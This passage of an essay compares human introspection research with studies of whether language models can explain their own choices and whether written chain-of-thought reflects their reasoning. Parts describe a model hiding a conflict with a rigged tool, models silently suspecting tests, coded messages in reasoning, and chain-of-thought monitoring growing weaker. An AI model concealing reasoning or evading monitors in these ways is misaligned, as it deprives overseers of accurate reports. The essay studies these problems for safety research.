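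He could also change the reason she gave and see whether her choice changes. If she says she chose A for the commute, and then learns that her office is moving closer to B, she should reconsider. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried something similar with a language model. They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in English, and another to turn the descriptions back into activity. One description indicated that the model was going to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both versions back into activity, and used the difference to steer the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

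Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss this and similar experiments, and argue that they don't prove the original descriptions right. In another experiment, researchers replaced a description's claim that the model's task rewarded even numbers with the claim that it penalized them, and the model's answers changed. The edit shows that this activity can affect the answers, but it may have worked like a new instruction, whatever the model was doing before. Similarly, news of an office move could make Ines care about a commute she had barely considered when she chose the flat.

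## Whether people and models know their own choices better than an observer does

Direct questions and decoys can reveal what Ines believes about her choice, but not whether she knows anything a careful observer couldn't work out. Suppose a friend watches her choose between a hundred pairs of flats. Afterwards, each of them writes down how much the commute, the rent and the light affected her choices. If Ines is only inferring this from her choices and from what people generally want in a flat, her friend has the same evidence and should do about as well. If she is consistently more accurate, she must be using information he doesn't have.

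In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their own choices with observers' explanations and found no advantage for the choosers, but the observers usually worked from a brief description. A fairer test would show observers the full situation and give them a reason to try. It would also measure what influenced the choice without relying on anyone's account.

### A hundred choices between homes

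Morris and colleagues met these conditions in five studies with 1,144 people in the United States, 723 who made choices and 421 who observed. In two studies, people chose between hypothetical homes to rent that differed in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before making each of their 100 choices.

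The researchers then asked people to rate how much each of the nine attributes had counted in their choices, and how well descriptions of three shortcuts matched what they had done. The researchers compared these answers with the weights and shortcuts that best explained the choices. For instance, if someone keeps giving up a better kitchen for a bigger home, the fitted weight for size will be higher than the one for the kitchen. When the researchers tested this fitting method on simulated choosers whose weights and shortcuts they had set, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and the shortcuts in at least 80% of cases.

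| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Stated and fitted weights, average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Whole method reported correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Observers' average correlation | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |

People who relied on a single attribute could score a perfect 1 just by naming it, which explains some of this accuracy. But without these people, the choosers' averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The averages were also similar when the researchers left out the attributes that people said they had ignored.

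Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to guess the average correlation for the homes. Their mean guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher. Senior faculty, who have presumably spent the longest reading about people's lack of self-knowledge, guessed lowest, averaging 0.32.

### Right about the weights, wrong about the method

The experts were better at predicting how many choosers would report their method correctly. They guessed 36%, which was almost exactly the share who did so for the homes. Random guessing would have been right one time in six, so the choosers knew something about their method, but more than half of them got at least one shortcut wrong.

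People can simplify a choice by basing it on a single attribute or by treating every attribute that matters as equally important. Both shortcuts change the weights, so a person who is wrong about using one will often be wrong about the weights too. People can also consider only which option is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. This shortcut keeps the weights the same but applies them to which option is better instead of to the size of the difference.

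Suppose Ines weights commute at 0.5 and rent at 0.3, and looks at two more flats. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), flat D scores 0.6 for commute and 0.2 for rent, while flat E scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Rule | Flat D | Flat E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how good each flat is | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.52 | E |
| Count only which flat is better | 0.5 (commute) | 0.3 (rent) | D |

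Ines could know both weights exactly and still be wrong about which rule she follows. She would be right that the commute matters most to her, but a friend who trusted her account of the rule would predict the wrong flat. People seem to know less about how they combined the factors than about how much each one counted. This may be because it's easier to notice that you keep looking at the commute than to notice whether you registered "shorter" or "four minutes shorter".

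The figures probably understate people's accuracy a little. A chooser counted as correct only if they were right about all three shortcuts, and the fitting procedure sometimes picks the wrong method. On a more forgiving measure, the methods people reported fitted their choices about half as well as the best-fitting method did, while random guesses fitted about a quarter as well.

### What the observers missed

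Each observer saw every pair of options that one chooser had seen, learned which option the chooser had picked, and had to click on the same one. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy and choosers did not, but the observers' correlations were still lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Choosers were also 24–35% more likely than observers to identify the right method.

The fitted weights are calculated entirely from the choices, so an observer with the right software could have matched them exactly. The choosers therefore knew something that could in principle be inferred, but that other people, with the same evidence and more motivation, failed to infer. This is still a problem for the view that people infer their own reasons as an observer would. The choosers had no software either, so if they had been reconstructing their weights from what they remembered of a hundred choices, they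 should have found it about as hard as the observers did.

The choosers may have had other private evidence, though. Someone who has always hated small rooms can report that size mattered without having noticed how she made any of these choices. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no better at judging choosers whose background was similar to their own. I don't find these checks very reassuring, since a person's background is weak evidence of whether she hates small rooms. Nisbett and Wilson would readily grant that people know such things about themselves. But they can't easily accept that this knowledge made the choosers so clearly more accurate than observers, because they thought observers would usually do just as well.

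Ericsson and Simon's theory fits the results better. The attributes were already in words, in a table, and people had time to read them. The researchers had also told the choosers at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which people renting a flat are rarely told to do, though not that they would have to report on it. But the choosers answered a general question about a long session, which Ericsson and Simon considered a poor way to find out what people were thinking. Perhaps they did well because many had settled on a simple rule early and could remember it.

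The biggest limitation is that people could rate only the nine attributes they were given, and the fitted models included nothing else. A slight preference for the option on the right, like the one in the stocking study, would have looked like random noise. The researchers also excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. A chooser could therefore have scored a perfect 1 while missing the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson studied. The test might show that Ines knows how much the commute and the light mattered to her, but it wouldn't measure the effect of the viewing order.

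Individual accuracy also varied widely around these averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. The researchers measured many traits, including reasoning ability and how much insight people thought they had, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. So a listener can't assume that someone who seems self-aware is giving a better account.

### Motives and schools

People have little reason to fool themselves about how they choose between homes, but motives are more sensitive. In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, five experiments with 2,191 people compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. The two correlated strongly, and people's reports were again more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers changed people's social preferences, their reports changed to match, so people weren't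 just reciting a fixed opinion of themselves. The one bias was that people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to distort how much they wanted to benefit others.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, were much more pessimistic about how well people know their own reasons for choosing a school. In their first study, people chose 14 times among three imaginary high schools, which differed on seven attributes such as graduation rate and average test score. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people stated and those revealed by their choices ranged from only 0.34 to 0.54, whether or not the people were parents. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that people "did not know" how much weight they had placed on each attribute.

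I think this is too strong. Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of seven weights. In the first study, even simulated choosers who followed their stated weights exactly reached only 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real participants. In all four studies, the stated weights also predicted the same school as the revealed weights in about four out of five decisions.

The correlation also measures something different from the one in the home-rental studies. Morris and colleagues checked, for each person, whether the attributes she rated highly were the ones that had influenced her choices. Cash and Oppenheimer checked, for each attribute, whether the people who claimed to weigh it most did weigh it more than others. Suppose everyone cares most about graduation rates and least about racial diversity, and says so. Each person will have a high correlation on the first measure. But if nobody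 can tell whether she cares about graduation rates slightly more than her neighbour does, the correlation on the second measure will be close to zero.

A theory that everyone shares can therefore produce a high score on the first measure, but not on the second. Morris and colleagues needed observers to deal with this problem in the first measure. A correlation of 0.52 suggests that people knew something about how their own priorities differed from other people's, although they might have got some of this from ideas about what "people like me" want in a school.

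### How a model described its own addition

With language models, researchers can sometimes trace the computation and compare it with the model's explanation, as Anthropic did in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum of 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, but the model described carrying the 1.

Anyone who went to school could have written this explanation without knowing anything about the model, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard it would not have been evidence of privileged access even if it had been right. Because it was apparently wrong, its source is easier to guess. Models learn from text in which people explain addition by carrying, and none of that text describes the paths this model developed during training. The model seems to have learned a way of explaining addition that differs from the way it adds.

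This is only one kind of sum in one older model, and people can make a similar mistake. An adult who adds 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 might still describe carrying when a child asks how it's done. But adults who had just carried a 1 would usually remember doing so, like the person who multiplied 36 by 24 aloud. The model had written no intermediate steps to look back at.

### Whether another model can explain it as well

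One wrong explanation doesn't show whether models' explanations generally contain anything that an outsider couldn't supply. To test this, Mayne and colleagues repeated their prediction experiment, but showed some observer models an explanation written by a model from a different family. That model had given the same answer to the original question.

The models' own explanations improved observers' predictions more than outsiders' explanations did. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced 35.9% of the possible improvement, compared with 31.7% for outsiders' explanations. Across five families, the advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and it held even when the outsider was a stronger model.

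The outsiders' explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit. These explanations seem to be useful mostly because they reflect general good sense about which facts would lead to a given answer, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease. The models' own explanations were sometimes worse than no explanation. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

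The small advantage that remains might not come from introspection. Most of the models reasoned before answering, and the outsiders couldn't see that reasoning. However, the Gemma 3 models didn't reason first and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest of the five. In a summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that models learned facts about themselves during training.

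How well an outsider predicts someone's choices may also depend on how similar the two are. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over earlier experiments, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Some researchers took this as evidence of privileged access. Critics replied that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and that a model resembles itself most. In the human case, an observer who was almost Ines's double could predict her choices by asking himself which flat he would take. Ines might be doing the same thing when she explains her choice, without remembering anything about how she made it.

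Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models had almost no advantage in forecasting their own behaviour. They tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and how this varied across academic subjects. When the models had only a description of the situation, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But a model's forecasts about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' forecasts about *themselves* predicted it better still (0.35).

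The comparison with the average is a bit unfair, because averaging several forecasts cancels out some of their errors. When Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's forecasts separately, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The models apparently have a theory of how AI systems behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought that people have a theory of how people behave. Asking about the model itself did lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points compared with asking the same abstract question about AI agents in general. People also misdescribe themselves when their motives don't match their standards, so this may be one of the closer parallels between people and models.

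These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed. Mayne and colleagues' models explained an answer to a question they had in front of them, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to forecast a rate across many separate conversations. The people choosing homes also had to summarize many choices, but they could remember making them, whereas a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others. Giving the models a record of their own past behaviour raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but another model with the same record reached 0.28, so having produced the behaviour apparently gave the models no advantage.

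### Reports that change with the wording

If a report describes something real, it shouldn't change just because someone has used more soothing language. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models the secretly impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With each action, the models also had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs, they had a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and resetting them to a neutral baseline. The tool had no effect on the task.

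After the models used this tool, their strain ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect, and none on Claude Opus 4.5's ratings. In two of the four models, the first tool's effect persisted even when Szeider told them that the soothing language was cosmetic and to report only on their progress.

Some of the fall in reported strain might have happened anyway, because the description invited models to use the tool when strain was high. But models with the soothing tool also reported less strain over the whole session. The task was the same with either tool, but the models' behaviour differed. Grok 4 used the soothing tool for 32% of its actions, compared with 10% for the neutral one. The other three models also used the soothing tool more often, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.1.

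The ratings are a bad guide to how the task is going. An observer who knew only that every submission had failed would judge it better. The ratings may still be accurate reports, because the wording may have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly, as Szeider acknowledges. Similarly, a patient who feels better after taking a sugar pill is telling the truth when she says so. Because the models rated strain rather than explaining their choices, the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether a model knows why it gave an answer.

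### What training changes

The tests on people and models follow the same logic, and in both, an outsider can explain the choices fairly well using general knowledge. But researchers can train a model on thousands of examples of its own choices, or train a different model on the same examples. An accurate self-explanation may then reflect what the model learned from those examples, which a different model may have learned too.

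Plunkett (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models could accurately report the weights they had learned to give to different attributes, and that training them to report these weights made them more accurate, even about other decisions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) extended this work in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the closest counterpart to the home-rental studies. They gave 100 fictional characters random preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and very little about its price. They trained models to choose as each character would, without stating the preferences. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily each of five attributes had counted.

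The largest model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. At one point in training, the weights fitted to its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences it was meant to learn, but only 0.25 with the weights it stated. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. It then described its choices about as accurately as the people choosing homes described theirs, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Two of the smaller models also learned to choose well, but the weights they stated tended to point in the wrong direction, and nobody has explained why.

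The model couldn't have used common sense, because the preferences were random, and it couldn't look back at its choices, because they were in other conversations. This rules out the methods available to the observers in the home-rental studies. But the model may have learned, as a separate fact, that Gregor Samsa hates noise, and repeated it without drawing on whatever produces its choices.

Atkinson and colleagues tested this by comparing the parts of the model that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. They used 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate reporter. On a scale where 1 means that the same parts mattered equally for both tasks, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This suggests that accurate reports often draw on what drives the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, and Atkinson and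 colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", like a person whose made-up explanation happens to be true.

Other researchers have compared how well a model learns to explain itself with how well another model learns to explain it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that came with a suggested answer. They then trained it to predict whether its answer would change without the suggestion and, if so, what the new answer would be. Its predictions were completely right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. Without this training, Qwen was right 9% of the time.

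This large advantage may have a simple explanation. Llama has to guess what Qwen would answer without the suggestion, whereas Qwen only has to answer the question, which needn't require any insight into how it reached its first answer. Ines could do something similar by imagining flat A with a longer commute and seeing whether she still wanted it. If she gets it right, she has identified a difference-maker, so I wouldn't dismiss this as a trick. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, which involved describing patterns in a Llama model's internal activity, the previous version of the model did as well as the model itself, so similarity seems to have been enough to do well there.

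Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage across a much wider range of behaviour. They looked for surprising behaviour by models in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. Gemma 3, for example, misdescribed the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made that mistake only once in 30. Training models on such experiments made them much better at predicting which edits would change their own behaviour. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

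These results might differ because the tasks differ. A model can easily work out which option it would pick on a multiple-choice question, but it is much harder for it to work out how often it would make a particular mistake in a long response. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations instead of yes-or-no predictions, the explanations helped weaker observer models but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

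Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, making the explanations it learned out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can sometimes match its new behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its responses would change without a particular cue, using answers that were correct before the training. They also penalized it for departing from its old behaviour, but its behaviour still changed slightly. In cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time across three sets of tasks, although it had never seen a description of that behaviour. It can't just have been repeating what it had learned, but it could have been working out its answers afresh, as Qwen may have done in Li and colleagues'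 experiment.

Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new one. Blandfort and Pawar had the same problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, and concluded that a model trained this way partly describes how it behaved before the training. This can happen to people too. If a friend tells Ines that she always falls for the last flat she sees, she may start to correct for it, and then her friend will no longer be right.

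## How reasoning written out before an answer differs from an explanation given afterwards

Ines could spend a week silently comparing flats, changing her mind several times, and then truthfully say, "I chose it for the commute." A standard language model has much less room for unwritten reasoning between words. To produce each token, it passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The model can look up results from its earlier passes, but it can't send a result from a high layer back to a low one except by writing it as a token. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than the stack allows, the model has to write out intermediate results and continue from them.

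Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count how many simple operations, such as adding two numbers, a model can do one after another between one readable output and the next. Operations done at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add both pairs at the same time and then add the two totals. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes only ten steps.

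Nobody knows how to find the exact depth of a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the limit for one pass is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 steps for the longest text the model can take, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. These steps are elementary operations, so a single step of reasoning may take many of them. The model may also have learned to do far less in one pass than the limit allows.

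This argument applies to long chains of reasoning, but not to large numbers of influences. Ines's choice between flats A and B amounted to adding four numbers. A model could weigh those four things, or a thousand, in a single pass without having to mention the viewing order. So a model may have to write out a long calculation and still be able to leave out a bias.

### A question in five steps

Suppose someone asks a model to find the capital of the state that contains Dallas, count the letters in the capital's name, square that number and add the digits of the result. The steps lead from Dallas to Texas, Austin, 6, 36 and 9, and each result depends on the one before.

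A model can work out at least the first of these results without writing it down. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern of activity representing Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin", although the model never wrote "Texas". When the researchers replaced this pattern with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

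The table shows what a model would have to write if it could manage only two of the five steps in each pass.

| Pass | Starts from | Stays inside the pass | Has to be written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dallas | Texas | Austin |
| 2 | Austin | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | Nothing | 9 |

A model that can do only one step per pass would have to write all five results, while one that can do five would need to write only "9". So if "Texas" is missing from the text, the model may not have needed to write it, and the omission doesn't show that the model skipped or concealed it.

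The number of steps a model can take in one pass depends on its training as well as its depth. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested questions about birth years in which the model first had to work out whose birth year to recall. Most models did little better than chance, even though they recalled single facts almost perfectly. The ability began to appear only in the largest models tested, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. Most of it disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Larger models may well do better. A model that takes two steps for each one it writes could, in principle, take twice as many reasoning steps in a text of the same length.

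The text also has to carry the results forward. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that models don't normally benefit from writing a long row of dots before they answer. Special training can make the dots useful, but they only let the model do more work in parallel and can't record an intermediate result, such as 36, for the next pass to use.

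### How the text and the answer can be connected

Suppose a model writes that flat A is closer to Ines's office and then recommends A. nostalgebraist describes three arrangements that could produce this output.

The most obvious possibility is that the question leads to the written reasoning, which leads to the answer. If so, the model would recommend option B if someone edited the reasoning to say that B was closer.

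Or the model may settle on an answer as it reads the question, and the same hidden reasoning then produces both the text and the answer. The text could be an accurate transcript of that reasoning, but editing it would not change the answer.

The answer can also depend on the text but not on its plain meaning. The model's text might give the commute as the reason for choosing A, while the choice of words carries a coded message that A's landlord pays a commission. Deleting the text would then change the recommendation, but readers would be misled about the reason for it.

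Many experiments test only for the first arrangement, by checking whether the answer follows from the text alone. nostalgebraist doubts that models should always pass these tests. For example, a machine could take over your voice, make you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and let go just before you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is ...". If you then say "French", your answer is true even though it contradicts your stated reasoning.

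### Putting a wrong step into the text

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on three fairly small models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the models then gave a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Harder reasoning |
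|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The kind of error varied between the columns, so the best evidence comes from comparing results for the same kind of error. When Jia and Mu introduced errors by changing only numbers, Gemma followed the error 3.9% of the time in school maths and 64.5% of the time in difficult arithmetic. Among general-knowledge subjects, which all used the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts". Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning goes from "decorative" to "load-bearing" as a task becomes harder for the model. The DeepSeek model fits this pattern less closely, perhaps because its training on reasoning taught it to check its work.

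"Decorative" is probably too strong, because the models could keep writing after the wrong step and so had a chance to redo the calculation correctly in the text. Someone who spots a bad line in their long multiplication and works it out again still needs the paper. The figure for harder reasoning may also be too high. In a random sample, human checkers found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of these cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. But the order of the three tests stayed the same, with 15% for general knowledge and none for school maths.

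### Writing on after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to find when a model's final answer becomes predictable. They trained a "probe", a small program that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity. They also cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer immediately. And they showed the unfinished text to another model and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the model is writing what looks like deliberation after its answer is more or less settled.

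This happened often on a general-knowledge test. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the start, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues calculate that stopping the model whenever the probe reached 95% would have kept 97% of its accuracy on this test with 68% fewer tokens.

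On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general-knowledge test and only 0.012 on the science questions. For another model, GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text was a poorer guide than DeepSeek-R1's to what was happening inside the model.

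Models often write things like "wait" and change direction. Boppana and colleagues think these moments are mostly genuine, because they were less common in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. They made up 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in those responses and 4.5% in its others. But the model still reconsidered in writing nearly half as often when the probe detected no real doubt. These moments also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence, so a reader who sees "wait" can't be sure that the model was ever unsure of its answer.

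### Steps that look important

Even when written reasoning affects the answer, it can be hard to see which steps made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models resume their reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made a setup error and would check again, which had no effect. Later it wrote, in much the same way, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

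Such steps are rare. In one set of maths problems, only 1.8% of the steps written by a small Qwen model made a clear difference of more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues trained other models to find these steps from the text. When the final answer was wrong, 55–60% of the models' top picks had mattered, but when it was right, only 8–16% had. In correct solutions, the steps that matter apparently read much like the others.

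This way of measuring importance can miss necessary steps. Someone who multiplies reliably will get 864 from 36 × 24 whether they resume just before or just after "4 times 6 is 24", so the step doesn't change their chance of success even though they couldn't finish without it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that larger models and models in "thinking" mode do better because they have effectively solved more problems before they start writing. Their evidence is that 61% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step with thinking mode, compared with 24% without. But the models still wrote out their reasoning each time they resumed, so they may just have become more reliable at working out the answer in writing.

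### Turning internal states into text

Researchers can also try to read what a model leaves unwritten. The experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" used a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes the activity at a single layer, which is a long list of numbers, and a second copy tries to reproduce the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers score as follows:

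1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

The scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what it would be if the second copy ignored the description and always guessed the average.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 itself before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. The user couldn't have known that the answer didn't come from the tool.

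Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In one scenario, the model didn't write that it suspected a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was suspicious.

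However, the descriptions often contain invented details. One wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular source. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

Šekrst and Geld raise a deeper objection, that a description can identify a state without explaining it. Suppose the description is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to reproduce the numbers, the second half could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model reached the answer "Austin".

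Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the difference was noisy, and they could check only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about its reasoning. Šekrst and Geld point out that apparent suspicion of a test might also be a response to how artificial the prompt looks. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling such descriptions "true" because nobody has an independent record of the computation to compare them with.

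### How much current models leave unwritten

In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The paper finds that depth has also grown slowly among models that anyone can download.

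Both claims could be true, because a better-trained model can do more with the same number of layers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Some design changes have the same effect. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models it had tested before release.

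These findings don't show what share of a model's reasoning goes unwritten. Sheffield and colleagues say it is unclear even which tasks to use to measure monitorability directly, which is one reason they prefer to track depth.

Other designs could loosen the limit on silent reasoning. Some proposed models would feed their internal state back in as input without turning it into words, so they could reason silently for as long as today's models reason in writing. For other models, the limit depends on whether people can understand the intermediate stages. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a passage and revises it repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model allows up to 608,016 unwritten steps if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, 28.6 times as many as the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can read the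 drafts, the limit falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times as many as Gemma 4.

### Thinking aloud, inner speech and looking back

A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, since both happen during the task. But people do about as well on average when they work in silence, so their speech mostly reports thinking that would have happened anyway. A model needs the text to solve a long problem, so its chain of thought is then more like working on paper, where a slip can change the answer. On an easy question, the model may not need the text any more than a person needs to speak, and a reader often can't tell whether the model needed it.

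Human reports and a model's written reasoning also leave things out for different reasons. People forget what they were thinking, whereas a model's earlier words normally stay in its input. The effects of practice are more alike. People who have practised a task stop reporting the routine steps, and a model that learns to take more steps per pass no longer needs to write the intermediate step "Texas". But Ericsson and Simon attribute the human omissions to people no longer attending to those steps, and nobody has shown that anything similar separates what a model writes from what it leaves out.

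nostalgebraist compares the text to the way people talk themselves through hard problems, either aloud or in their heads. Inner speech may be the better comparison, since it can be part of the thinking and doesn't need a listener. Unlike inner speech, though, a chain of thought leaves an exact record. And because nobody has such a record of a person's inner speech, the comparison can't tell us how complete a chain of thought is likely to be.

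An explanation a user requests after the answer is more like a retrospective report, but the model can draw on any written reasoning still in its input, while Ines has to rely on her memory.

But Ines can adapt her explanation to the person asking. Models seem less able to do this with their chains of thought, since OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that they had difficulty controlling them. If a chain of thought omits a cause, the model is therefore less likely to have left it out deliberately than Ines is when she fails to tell a landlord something. Models may be gaining this control, because OpenAI found in November that training with rewards and training on model-written text can both increase it.

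### What training rewards

Models first learn to predict text that people have written, so the words in a chain of thought tend to mean what they mean to us. Later training often rewards correct answers, whether or not the chain of thought explains anything to a reader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has so far shaped the text less than the earlier training did, but that this could change if developers do much more of it.

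Boppana and colleagues compare models with cooperative speakers, who are truthful, relevant and brief, as in Hilton's account. A model that stays relevant and avoids errors is more likely to get the answer right, so training encourages both. Training doesn't reward it for being brief or for saying that it has already settled on an answer, which could explain why DeepSeek-R1 went through the same four options three times. nostalgebraist expects written reasoning to become misleading when training discourages a model from revealing its real reasoning. If developers penalized a model for writing that a landlord's commission had influenced its recommendation, it might learn to stop mentioning the commission and still recommend the same flat.

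## Whether a model that omits a hint is misreporting or leaving something out

Suppose a letting agency wants to know whether its model would mention a landlord's commission that had influenced a recommendation. It could run a hint test by adding a cue to a question, seeing whether the model's answer changes to match, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always in the same position. On new questions, the models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers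 but no mention of the pattern.

The stocking study has much the same structure. The table compares it with a common version of the hint test.

| | Stocking study | Hint test |
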